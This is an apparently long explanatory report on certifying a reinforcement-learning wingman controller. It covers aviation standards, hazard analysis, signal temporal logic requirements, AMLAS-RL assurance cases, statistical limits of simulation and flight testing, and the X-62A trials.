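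DO-178C is used on both sides of the Atlantic because an international committee wrote it and both authorities accepted it. A joint group from two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, is trying to produce a similarly shared standard for machine learning, named both ED-324 and ARP6983. Like EASA's guidance, it follows a W-shaped process. It also adds a layer for the learned component between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware.

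The first version of the standard covers only models trained offline by supervised learning, and only at assurance levels C and D. The group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) still cites the 2025 consultation draft, which is weak evidence that the final text was not yet in use. Even once published, the standard would not cover the rejoin policy.

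EASA is concerned about timing because it needs the standard to support its own rules. The FAA thinks the standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model.

The FAA learns from individual applications, using existing rules wherever it can and agreeing on new kinds of evidence with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours starting with functions that can do little harm and gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in service. Only learned systems, which would include a policy whose weights are fixed before flight, qualify for the first approvals.

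Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, went through this process with a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The company chose a function at assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted a way of showing compliance.

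This is a precedent for approving a neural network, but a limited one for the wingman. The altitude network could be compared with the algorithm it replaced, which gives an expected answer for each input. The wingman has no such reference, and its output goes to the controls without a pilot in between.

The same difficulty affects the characteristics the FAA has told industry it wants in a trained model. Precision measures how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data, and expected error is a statistical estimate of how far predictions will be off. Neither has an obvious meaning when nobody has recorded the correct command. Sensitivity, the change in output when an input changes slightly, is easier to apply, and the neural network verification contest checked much the same property for the rejoin controller. The FAA also asks for a statistical level of confidence and for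 data that cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The FAA classes a model's outputs as intended or unintended according to whether the inputs lie within the operational design domain. Taken literally, this definition would make a turn into the lead aircraft during an ordinary rejoin intended behaviour. The applicant would have to rule it out with a separate requirement on the distance between the aircraft.

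### A proposal for reinforcement learning

Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to fill the gap two years before EASA's draft. They sort applications into four levels by the severity of the worst foreseeable outcome and how much authority the software has. The levels run from D to A, like the assurance levels, and an applicant at Level A must also meet the requirements for all the lower levels.

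| Subject | Level D (minor consequences) | Level A (catastrophic consequences) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Examples of successful decisions in expected situations | For neural networks, use only in combinations of state and action that the applicant has tested |
| Training environment | A declaration that it fairly represents the real one | The real environment under safe conditions, or a high-fidelity simulator, with all ranges of uncertainty tested |
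| Vehicle | A declaration that the training model is fair | Training with real data from the vehicle, and safeguards for when it performs abnormally |
| Actions | A map from common states to actions, none of them illegal | No illegal actions or temporary "bad" states, with safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | A declaration that the policy is robust | Tests of all ranges of operation and worst cases, with safeguards that predict hazards |
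| Updates | A declaration that existing functions still work | A new certification after any change |

The rows on the environment and the vehicle address what makes reinforcement learning different. The policy learns the vehicle's limits from how the simulated vehicle responds, and it relies on those limits staying the same. A failed reaction wheel or controls that respond late can break this assumption. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore want the developer to declare every assumption about the vehicle and to examine communication delays. They also require an analysis of how long the software takes to choose an action.

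Their restriction to tested combinations cannot be met literally, because distance and speed vary continuously and the wingman will almost never be in exactly a state that somebody tested. Testing a grid of states instead would be impractical for the three-dimensional rejoin described earlier, which needs 10²⁰ points. Checking a million of them per second would take about three million years. The developer would also need an argument about what the policy does between the points.

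The ban on temporary "bad" states also needs a precise definition of "bad". If it means far from the goal, the ban would rule out manoeuvres that an underactuated vehicle needs, such as turning away from the slot when the wingman is closing too fast. If it means that no available control can keep the vehicle safe, the ban makes sense, but the applicant must then know the safe set or a subset of it.

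The reason to recertify a network after every change is that further training for one situation can alter the weights that handle others. At Level B, Ribeiro and colleagues would let a developer certify an extension separately if the developer can show that it does not change the existing behaviour. They would not allow this at Level A, so adapting a wingman to a new type of lead aircraft would mean restarting certification.

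EASA's draft and the Delft proposal both require more evidence as the consequences of failure grow. EASA rates the severity of a failure and the role of people on separate scales, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues combine them into one. Ribeiro and colleagues also require tests of all ranges of operation at Level A, while EASA, in mefby's account, starts by accepting that exhaustive verification is impossible. EASA's position is therefore more achievable for a neural network, but it relies heavily on the stated operating domain and on whatever protection surrounds the policy.

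The Delft proposal has no official standing. As of 2024, the Delft researchers had yet to apply it to a reinforcement learning system near the end of development, and they hoped to refine it with regulators. Like EASA's guidance, it depends on requirements that the applicant must supply. A developer cannot show that the wingman never takes an illegal action until someone has worked out which distances, closing speeds and commands to forbid.

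## How are safety requirements for a formation-flying controller derived?

To derive safety requirements, developers list the unacceptable losses, then work out which conditions could lead to them and which commands could bring those conditions about. They can't derive these requirements from the reward, because it ranks flights from better to worse instead of ruling some out altogether.

### From losses to hazards

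Safety requirements for a formation-flying controller can be derived using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. It covers broken parts, design errors, human mistakes, and bad interactions between parts that work correctly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test, nicknamed Have Leash, in which a neural network flies the rejoin in a modified F-16 or a Learjet.

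The team first identified five types of accident, which in STPA means any unacceptable loss: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. It then identified six hazards that could lead to these accidents and turned each hazard into a constraint.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Safety constraint |
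|---|---|---|
| Aircraft breaks minimum separation from another aircraft or terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Keep the minimum separation |
| Aircraft loses control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Maintain control |
| Aircraft leaves its allowed airspace | All of the above, and the consequences of entering prohibited airspace | Stay in the allowed airspace |
| Aircraft manoeuvres too aggressively | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Stay within the limits of the pilot and the structure |
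| Aircraft fails to keep its data | Mission failure | Store data until someone retrieves them |
| Aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Mission failure | Carry out the planned operations |

### Who controls what

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts command others and what information they get back. The top level of the Have Leash diagram shows a ground station, the crewed lead, the wingman and any other aircraft nearby. The ground station runs the test, the lead flies a planned manoeuvre and reports its position, and the wingman is mainly responsible for avoiding a collision.

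The wingman's network issues pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands. These go through a protection system that can correct them, and then to a selector, which passes either the corrected commands or the safety pilot's to the airframe. A separate monitor switches control to the pilot if the pilot asks for it or the aircraft exceeds limits on, for example, airspeed or load. The airframe sends the states of both aircraft back to the network, the protection system, the monitor and the crew.

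The analysts ask how each signal in the diagram could be unsafe. A part might send a command when it should not, fail to send one, send it too early or too late, or send it for too long or too short a time. For each of these unsafe control actions, the analysts describe a scenario that could cause it and write a requirement to prevent it.

For a collision, the steps are:

1. **Accident:** somebody dies or an aircraft is lost.
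2. **Hazard:** the wingman breaks its minimum separation from the lead.
3. **Constraint:** the aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation requirements.
4. **Unsafe control action:** the network issues a command that would break the separation.
5. **Scenario:** the network's training did not take safety constraints into account.
6. **Requirement:** developers shall train the network with penalties for breaking certain limits, use the protection system during training, or both.

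The last step governs how developers train the network but does not limit what the network may do. An inspector could confirm that training included the penalties, and the network could still fly into the lead aircraft, as the invented policy A did despite its collision penalty. The constraint in step 3 is the requirement that an engineer can check against the aircraft's behaviour, once somebody has chosen a distance.

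### How many requirements resulted

The six constraints led to 86 numbered requirements. Of these, 42 concern what the lead communicates to the wingman, and 44 concern signals inside the wingman. Only five deal directly with the signal that carries the network's commands. The tables cover seven of the 17 internal signals and one of the nine links between aircraft and ground. The team describes the requirements as early-stage.

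Many of the 42 requirements repeat the same sensor checks for position, speed, fuel, wind and so on. Others address mistakes that someone studying only the network would miss. For example, the protection system must use the units that the selector expects, because a speed in feet per second would be dangerous if the selector read it as knots. The lead must also sample all parts of its position report at the same moment.

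Some requirements still need numbers. For example, the wingman must have "reasonable tolerance" for small delays in the lead's reports. A tester needs to know how old a measurement may be, because if the wingman is closing at 10 m/s, a separation measurement that is one second old is 10 metres too large.

The team also wrote four soft constraints, which the protection system does not enforce. When the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should fly no higher than the lead so that the safety pilot can see it. Between 300 and 100 feet, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also stay 50 feet away from the lead's path from the last minute to avoid its jet wash.

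A rule's meaning can change when engineers turn it into a formula, as happened with the closing-speed rule. The printed formula calculates the horizontal speed of one aircraft relative to the other, but leaves out the limit of 10 feet per second. Restoring the limit would not fully fix the formula, because relative speed is not the same as closing speed. A wingman that crosses behind the lead at 15 feet per second without getting nearer would exceed the formula's limit while still obeying the rule.

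### Writing requirements as formulas

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines its basic element as a comparison f(s) ≥ c, where s is the state and c is a fixed number. Engineers combine these comparisons using "and", "or" and "not", and the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Each temporal operator can carry a time interval [a, b], which *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* (2021) identifies as what distinguishes STL from general temporal logic.

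Let d be the distance between the two aircraft and e the wingman's distance from its assigned slot, both in metres. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", two requirements for a one-minute rejoin are:

φ₁ = G[0, 60] (d ≥ 50)

φ₂ = F[0, 40] G[0, 20] (e ≤ 5)

The first requirement is a separation of at least 50 metres throughout the minute. The second is that the wingman come within 5 metres of its slot in the first 40 seconds of the flight, then stay that close for at least 20 seconds. The Have Leash team's definition of a successful rejoin also requires the wingman to hold its position for a minimum time, but sets no deadline for reaching it.

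A formula is either true or false of a given flight, but STL also assigns it a robustness value, ρ, which is positive if the flight satisfies the formula and negative if the flight violates it. The size of ρ indicates roughly how far the measurements could shift before the verdict changed. The rules are:

- For a comparison, ρ is the margin, so d ≥ 50 has robustness d − 50.
- For "and", ρ is the smaller of the two values.
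- For "always", ρ is the smallest value in the time interval.
- For "eventually", ρ is the largest value in the time interval.

Suppose the slot is 60 metres directly behind a lead that flies straight, and the wingman approaches from behind:

| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation d (m) | 120 | 90 | 70 | 56 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| d − 50 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
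| Distance from slot e (m) | 60 | 30 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 − e | −55 | −25 | −5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The smallest value of d − 50 is 6, so φ₁ has robustness +6. For φ₂, the smallest values of 5 − e in the 20-second windows starting at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds are −55, −25, −5, 1 and 3. The largest is 3, so φ₂ has robustness +3. The two requirements together have robustness +3, the smaller of the two values.

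If the deadline were 20 seconds instead of 40, only the first three windows would count, and φ₂ would have robustness −5. This value would be in metres, even though the wingman's failure was arriving late. Requirements in different units are also hard to combine, because the smaller of 6 metres and 2 metres per second means little until an engineer puts both on a common scale.

The verdict also depends on how often the separation is sampled. Suppose the wingman in the table is still closing at 4 m/s at 30 seconds and then brakes at 1 m/s². The separation falls to 48 metres four seconds later and can be back at 58 metres by the next sample. The true robustness of φ₁ would then be −2, although the value computed from the samples is +6.

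A recording can also end too soon to show a violation. If it ends with the wingman 90 metres away and closing at 10 m/s, φ₁ has robustness +40, even though braking can no longer prevent a violation. An engineer can instead require that at least 50 metres of separation would remain after full braking. The same state then has robustness −10, so the engineer can detect the coming violation before the aircraft get too close.

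### An early example from quadcopters

Control engineers have long judged controllers by how quickly the vehicle responds to a sudden change in the command, how far it overshoots, and how much error remains. In *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) wrote these measures in a version of STL and applied them to learned controllers that had to make a simulated 28-gram quadcopter follow commanded rates of roll, pitch and yaw.

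Let x be the actual rate, q the new commanded rate and s the size of the change. For an upward change, the overshoot and offset requirements amount to:

G[0, 0.25] (x − q < 0.1s)

G[0.25, 0.5] (|x − q| < 0.05s)

Any overshoot must be less than 10% of the change during the first quarter-second, and the vehicle must stay within 5% for the next quarter-second. A third formula measures the rise time, or how long the vehicle takes to come close to the commanded rate.

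The training reward measured only the distance between the actual and commanded rates and included none of these requirements. The team trained networks in 240 configurations, saved 30 versions of each, and tested every version on 100 simulated flights. The better of two conventional controllers never exceeded the overshoot limit, but it met the offset limit after only 0.5% of the changes in command. The best network from one training algorithm met the offset limit 99.5% of the time and had an average rise time of 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.41 for the conventional controller, but it exceeded the overshoot limit about 3% of the time.

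Those violations were brief spikes. Bernini and colleagues could not eliminate them with any of the four training algorithms they tried, but they expected that adding correctness objectives to the training would make the spikes much smaller. The average distance from the commanded rate alone would have favoured the network and would not have shown that it overshot more often than the controller it outperformed.

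Researchers still use STL in this way. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a network to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 and required the airspeed to stay within a set band during the last seconds of each manoeuvre. Software can also learn STL formulas from recorded flights, but these formulas describe a policy's past behaviour and don't establish what it must do.

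### From a hazard to a failure rate

An STL formula is evaluated on a single flight, while certification targets limit how often a failure may occur over many flights. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a measurable requirement on a neural network from such a target. The example network detects no-entry signs at airports so that the aircraft can warn its crew. A malfunction of the warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. After dividing this limit among the parts that could cause the malfunction, Pai allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

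The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails on seven or more images. If each image fails independently with probability p, the probability of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings P down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. He then uses Hoeffding's bound to find how many test images would measure p accurately enough, and arrives at about 26,400 independent samples.

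Consecutive images are not independent, since glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case where detection either succeeds in all 12 images or fails in all 12, a detector with p = 0.1 would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. A detector can therefore meet the target for single images and still exceed the limit on missed signs, which is what matters for safety. Pai accepts that the images are correlated, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them, so verification must use realistic sequences.

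Only part of the method applies to the wingman. A developer can measure how often rejoins violate φ₁ and use the hazard analysis to set a limit on that rate, but cannot count wrong commands the way Pai counts missed images, because there is no list of correct commands.

### Building the argument: AMLAS-RL

A developer also has to explain why the requirements, training and test results together justify a claim of safety. Engineers call this structured argument, with its evidence, an assurance case. Researchers at the University of York had already published a method for building one around a machine-learned component, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), but it assumed supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it into AMLAS-RL, which has six stages:

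1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. Translate them into requirements that the machine learning engineers can use.
3. Set data requirements, and write plans for training, internal testing and verification.
4. Design the reward, train the policy and test it.
5. Have a separate team verify the policy.
6. Put the policy into the full system and test it in realistic scenarios.

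Each stage contributes part of the argument, and a failure at one stage sends the developers back to an earlier one.

Stage 3 changes the most. In the older method, this stage produces datasets, which the developers check for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. AMLAS-RL has no fixed dataset, so the stage produces the three plans instead, and the developers apply the four checks to the simulator and the training process. For a rejoin, accuracy would mean that the simulated aircraft banks as slowly as the real one, and balance would mean that enough episodes include fast approaches. The developers do not see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

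Stage 2 also changes, because a policy with full control of a vehicle largely determines how the whole system behaves. Its requirements therefore overlap with the system's, and engineers have to state them over sequences of actions. A supervised sign detector, by contrast, has its own requirements, such as a maximum miss rate.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The reward increases when the vehicle makes progress towards the goal and decreases when it enters an unsafe zone or collides.

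| Test | Reached goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts (500 trials) | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Simplified mathematical model (built from 5,000 trials) | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy passed on random starts but failed two of the three requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to stage 3. For a wingman, an equivalent test would start many episodes at short range and high closing speed, conditions that random starts might rarely produce.

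Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true success rate could be 57%. Similarly, a result of 57.6% in 250 trials does not prove that the true rate is below 60%. The requirement limits the number of steps each mission spends in unsafe zones, but the results are averages across missions. If half the missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and half spent 27, the average of 16 would be acceptable even though half the missions broke the limit.

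In stage 1, AMLAS-RL also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. Its example assumes that the simulator perfectly copies the vehicle and its surroundings. A physical robot was planned for later work, and the policy never qualified for stage 6. The example therefore shows how to organise a safety argument and find a gap in it, but does not complete the argument that the policy is safe.

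### Hazards that nobody imagined

If the first stage takes the requirements as given, everything depends on the hazard analysis, which can include only the hazards people think of. The Have Leash team took its first three hazards from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and gathered many of its accident scenarios in interviews. Both sources reflect past experience, which includes very little flying by neural networks.

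The team assumes that the pilots or ground crew will notice when conditions go beyond what it foresaw, and that the pilots will then take over. Expecting them to notice is reasonable for icing or an unexpected aircraft, but less so for a change that nobody can see. The wake-tracking follower described earlier drifted towards sinking air when the leader's wake was weaker than in training, and a pilot looking out of the window would not have seen the difference.

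A safety constraint applies whatever the cause of the hazard. The wingman must keep its distance whether the threat comes from a faulty sensor, an unusual wake or something nobody has thought of. Going through every signal also helps analysts notice things they would otherwise miss. In the Have Leash study, it showed the need for six more signals and a check that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the airspace boundary before the network takes over.

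This answers the objection for unknown causes of a known hazard, although evidence that the constraint holds still covers only the tested or modelled conditions. It doesn't help with a hazard missing from the list. Imrie and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It could meet all three of its requirements and still damage its cargo.

AMLAS-RL partly addresses this by having developers log the sequences of states that lead to failures once the policy is part of the full system. They can then add the missing requirement and retrain the policy. That works well for a delivery vehicle in a test area, but a wingman's first unforeseen failure could be a collision with a crewed aircraft.

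## How much can simulation and flight testing show?

Once a requirement is set, such as keeping 50 metres from the lead aircraft, a developer can run thousands of rejoins and count the violations. Counting works well for failures that happen once in a hundred flights, but collisions with a crewed aircraft must be far rarer.

### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose a policy fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of flying n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). After a clean record of that length, the developer cannot conclude that λ is zero, but can rule out any rate that would have made such a record unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest remaining rate satisfies

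e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a controller flies n hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. To bring that limit down to the large-aeroplane target of one failure per billion hours, the controller must fly about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

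Flight programmes fall far short of this. Lockheed Martin (2023) reported that an AI agent had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can control, for more than 17 hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened, 17 hours cannot rule out a failure every six hours. The bound also assumes a single, unchanged policy, so any change that could affect the policy's behaviour resets n to zero. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the X-62A team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights.

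Simulation is much faster. A thousand simulators running at 100 times real time simulate 100,000 flight hours every hour, so they would take about 3.4 years to reach three billion flight hours. A developer can shorten this by simulating only the dangerous part of each flight. If the wingman makes one six-minute rejoin per flight hour and could hit the lead only then, the same simulators would finish three billion rejoins in about four months.

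Developers already run this many simulations for training. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes an agent that learned to evade missiles through billions of simulated missions, run within hours. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle. The bound applies to the real aircraft only if the simulator behaves like that aircraft and presents each kind of scenario as often as it occurs in service.

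An unrealistic mix of scenarios is enough to make a simulated collision rate wrong. Suppose the lead brakes hard in one real rejoin out of 1,000, and the policy collides in 1% of those cases. The true collision rate is then one in 100,000 rejoins. If the simulator's designer makes the lead brake hard in only one rejoin out of 100,000, the simulated rate is one in ten million. Simulating more rejoins would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this hundredfold error.

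### Searching for failures

With random sampling, nearly all the test time goes to uneventful flights. Falsification searches for a failure directly by treating the test as an optimisation problem. The engineer chooses what may vary, such as the starting positions, the wind and the lead's manoeuvres, and a program searches for the combination with the lowest robustness. Robustness is the signal temporal logic margin, which turns negative when a flight breaks its requirement.

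For example, a wingman might start 140 metres behind its lead, closing at 10 m/s, and immediately brake at 0.6 m/s². If the lead holds its speed, the gap shrinks to about 57 metres, which gives a robustness of +6.7 against the 50-metre limit. The search then tries runs in which the lead slows down slightly. The robustness is +3.8 when the lead brakes at 0.02 m/s², +0.7 at 0.04, and −2.6 at 0.06. Only the last run is unsafe. The search finds it by following the drop in robustness across the safe runs, which a record of only passes and failures would not show.

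Real searches vary many quantities at once, and each simulated flight may be slow. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes using Bayesian optimisation to choose which flights to simulate. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the robustness of untried flights and the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tests a flight where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high.

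Falsification finds a specific failed flight that an engineer can replay, diagnose and turn into a new requirement. It does not estimate how often the controller fails, and the failure it finds may require a gust that occurs once in a thousand years.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Engineers developed it to test airborne collision-avoidance systems. It trains a second policy, the adversary, to make the controller fail by controlling the disturbances. In a typical design, the adversary receives a large bonus for causing a failure and, at each step, a score equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary scores highest by finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

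Suppose the wingman hits the lead if one position reading is wrong by six standard deviations, or if four readings in a row are each wrong by two. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the second sequence is e^(-16/2) / e^(-36/2), or about 22,000, times as likely as the first. An engineer should therefore worry about the four smaller errors first. Baheri and colleagues note that the method can miss particularly sparse failures and tends to return variations on failures it has already found. Fifty reported collisions may therefore have one cause, and fixing it may leave another cause undiscovered.

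Importance sampling does estimate a rate. The engineer deliberately makes rare conditions common, then gives each failure a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ), summed over the runs that fail,

where N is the number of runs, p(w) is the probability of conditions w in service, and q(w) is their probability in the test.

In the hard-braking example, p is 0.001. If the engineer makes the lead brake hard in half of 10,000 simulated rejoins, about 50 will end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would include about ten cases of hard braking and would probably produce no collisions.

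The estimate is reliable only if failures occur under the conditions the engineer expected. The other 5,000 rejoins, with no hard braking, had no collisions, but by the 3/n rule their collision rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the estimated total. The engineer also has to know that leads brake hard once in 1,000 rejoins.

When a search finds no failures, the result is harder to interpret than a set of random tests that all pass. It shows only that one search method, with one budget and one simulator, did not find a failure. The 3/n bound does not apply, because the program chose its tests instead of drawing them as they would occur in service. The search may have stopped too early or settled in a region where every small change makes the flight safer. The rejoin network makes this problem worse because it picks one of sixteen commands, and a tiny change in distance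 can switch its choice from a left turn to a right turn. The margin can then drop suddenly, even if nearby tests show no sign of it.

### Combining fast and realistic simulators

A simple simulator can run many more flights than a detailed one, but some of the failures it finds will be artefacts, and it will miss some real ones. Baheri and colleagues propose mixed-fidelity testing, which combines simulators that differ in fidelity, or realism. In one version, the optimiser chooses both the disturbance and the simulator at each step. In the other, an adversary that learns in the simple simulator guides the search in the detailed one, and results from the detailed simulator are used to correct what the adversary learned.

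The evidence in this position paper is preliminary. In a grid world, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares, the second approach needed fewer runs of the more realistic simulator while still aiming to find as many failures as possible. A planned flight test would use an octocopter and simulated traffic. The FAA funded the work, but the paper states that it does not represent FAA policy.

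For an underactuated aircraft, a simple model can direct the search away from failures. A planar simulator lets the wingman turn instantly, so it would give the earlier turning example, which starts 90 metres behind the lead, a robustness of +20, and the program would search elsewhere. If the turn takes three seconds to begin, the correct value is −8. Mixed-fidelity testing therefore needs to use some of its high-fidelity runs on cases that appear safe in the simple simulator.

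### Where the simulator differs from the aircraft

Even the most detailed simulator differs from the aircraft, and delay is a common cause. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), simulators often assume that a quadcopter's motors respond immediately, but in tests on very small drones, the motors took about 0.15 seconds to make roughly two-thirds of a commanded change in speed. This delay, called the time constant, is much longer than the interval between commands.

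Developers usually respond by varying the simulator during training, which they call domain randomisation. For example, *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied each drag coefficient of a simulated quadcopter by up to 50% either way. It also imitated delay by driving the simulated vehicle with an average of the network's earlier outputs over an 80-millisecond window. A policy trained this way has to cope with a range of vehicles, which may include the real one, but this training doesn't prepare it for effects that nobody thought to vary.

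Few fixed-wing examples include real flights. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) is one of the most informative. It describes a model-sized aircraft that uses a camera to fly into other drones. Its purpose is the opposite of a wingman's, but its policy commands the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder with no conventional autopilot in between. The team estimated the aircraft's aerodynamics from three measurement flights and trained the policy in simulation. A pilot on the ground could retake control at any time.

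Early flights went badly, partly because the on-board computer supplied data 10 to 20 times a second, while the policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. An aircraft rolling at 90 degrees per second turns about two degrees between updates at 50 per second, and nine degrees at 10 per second. The slower updates changed the closed loop even though the policy was the same.

Sensor error probably caused another problem. In eight attempts against a moving virtual target, the aircraft came within three metres four times and missed twice. The team aborted the other two when the aircraft steered away from the target. They think the software that estimates the target's position had produced values far outside those seen in training.

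The team also did not try to simulate flight after a stall, and instead penalised the policy for approaching one. This is sensible for training, but the simulator therefore provides no evidence about what the policy would do in a stalled aircraft. A simulator for the wingman would have a similar gap if it left out the lead's wake.

Each training episode stopped when the aircraft reached the target, but the real flight continued, and the aircraft made unexpected, aggressive manoeuvres to get the target back in view. A rejoin policy whose training episodes end when the aircraft reaches its slot could behave just as unexpectedly a second after arriving.

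Eight flights allow only a rough comparison with simulation. Four successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 84%. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 83% of chases from behind and 47% of approaches at 45 degrees, both within that range, so the flights cannot show whether either figure holds in the air. Van Hamersveld and colleagues also trained more than 120 policies and report only on the one that worked in flight. Their later interceptions of real, manoeuvring aircraft show that transfer from simulation is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

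Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and flight in two ways. They can test the vehicle model by replaying a real flight's recorded commands in the simulator, starting from the same state, and measuring how far the simulated path drifts from the real one. They can also test the closed loop by having the policy fly the same scenario in both and comparing the results, which can expose small errors that feedback amplifies.

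In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried out algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's real flights reproduce its simulated performance, as part of a missile-evasion project called Have Remy. Defence Industry Europe reports more than 100 test points and "consistent transfer" from simulation, and says engineers later recreated the agents' real behaviour in simulation.

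The measured difference between simulation and flight can be used as a safety margin. If the simulator's predictions of separation are never wrong by more than 8 metres, a simulated rejoin that keeps at least 58 metres of separation supports the claim that the real one would keep at least 50 metres. A hundred flights can make the 8-metre limit plausible for ordinary rejoins, but they provide much less evidence about the rare cases in which collisions are most likely.

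### What has flown

The X-62A trials are the clearest case of reinforcement learning in a full-sized fighter. They were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022, when agents from four developers flew against simulated opponents. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations. In 2023, agents flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it.

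Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the four developers, confirms that the company used reinforcement learning, among other techniques, and ran millions of simulated dogfights a day. DARPA's announcement does not give the training method for each agent. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, and according to Kohler they never had to during the dogfights.

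Before flight, Shield AI expected its agents to win more than 90% of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones. In the air, the aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet apart. The Air Force and DARPA would not tell Defense News how often the AI had beaten the human pilot. The programme manager said the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents".

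The separation rule of 1,000 feet (about 305 metres) limits how much these flights can contribute to the case for a wingman, because a rejoin to a slot 60 metres behind the lead would have broken it long before the rejoin ended. One finding still applies to a wingman. Test pilots judged that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and recommended limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. The win rates had not revealed this problem, and experienced people noticed it only by watching real flights. The engineers then added the limit to training.

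In April 2026, in a Test Pilot School project called Have Heat, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no count. A spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI locked onto the targets itself, whereas people had done so in the earlier dogfights.

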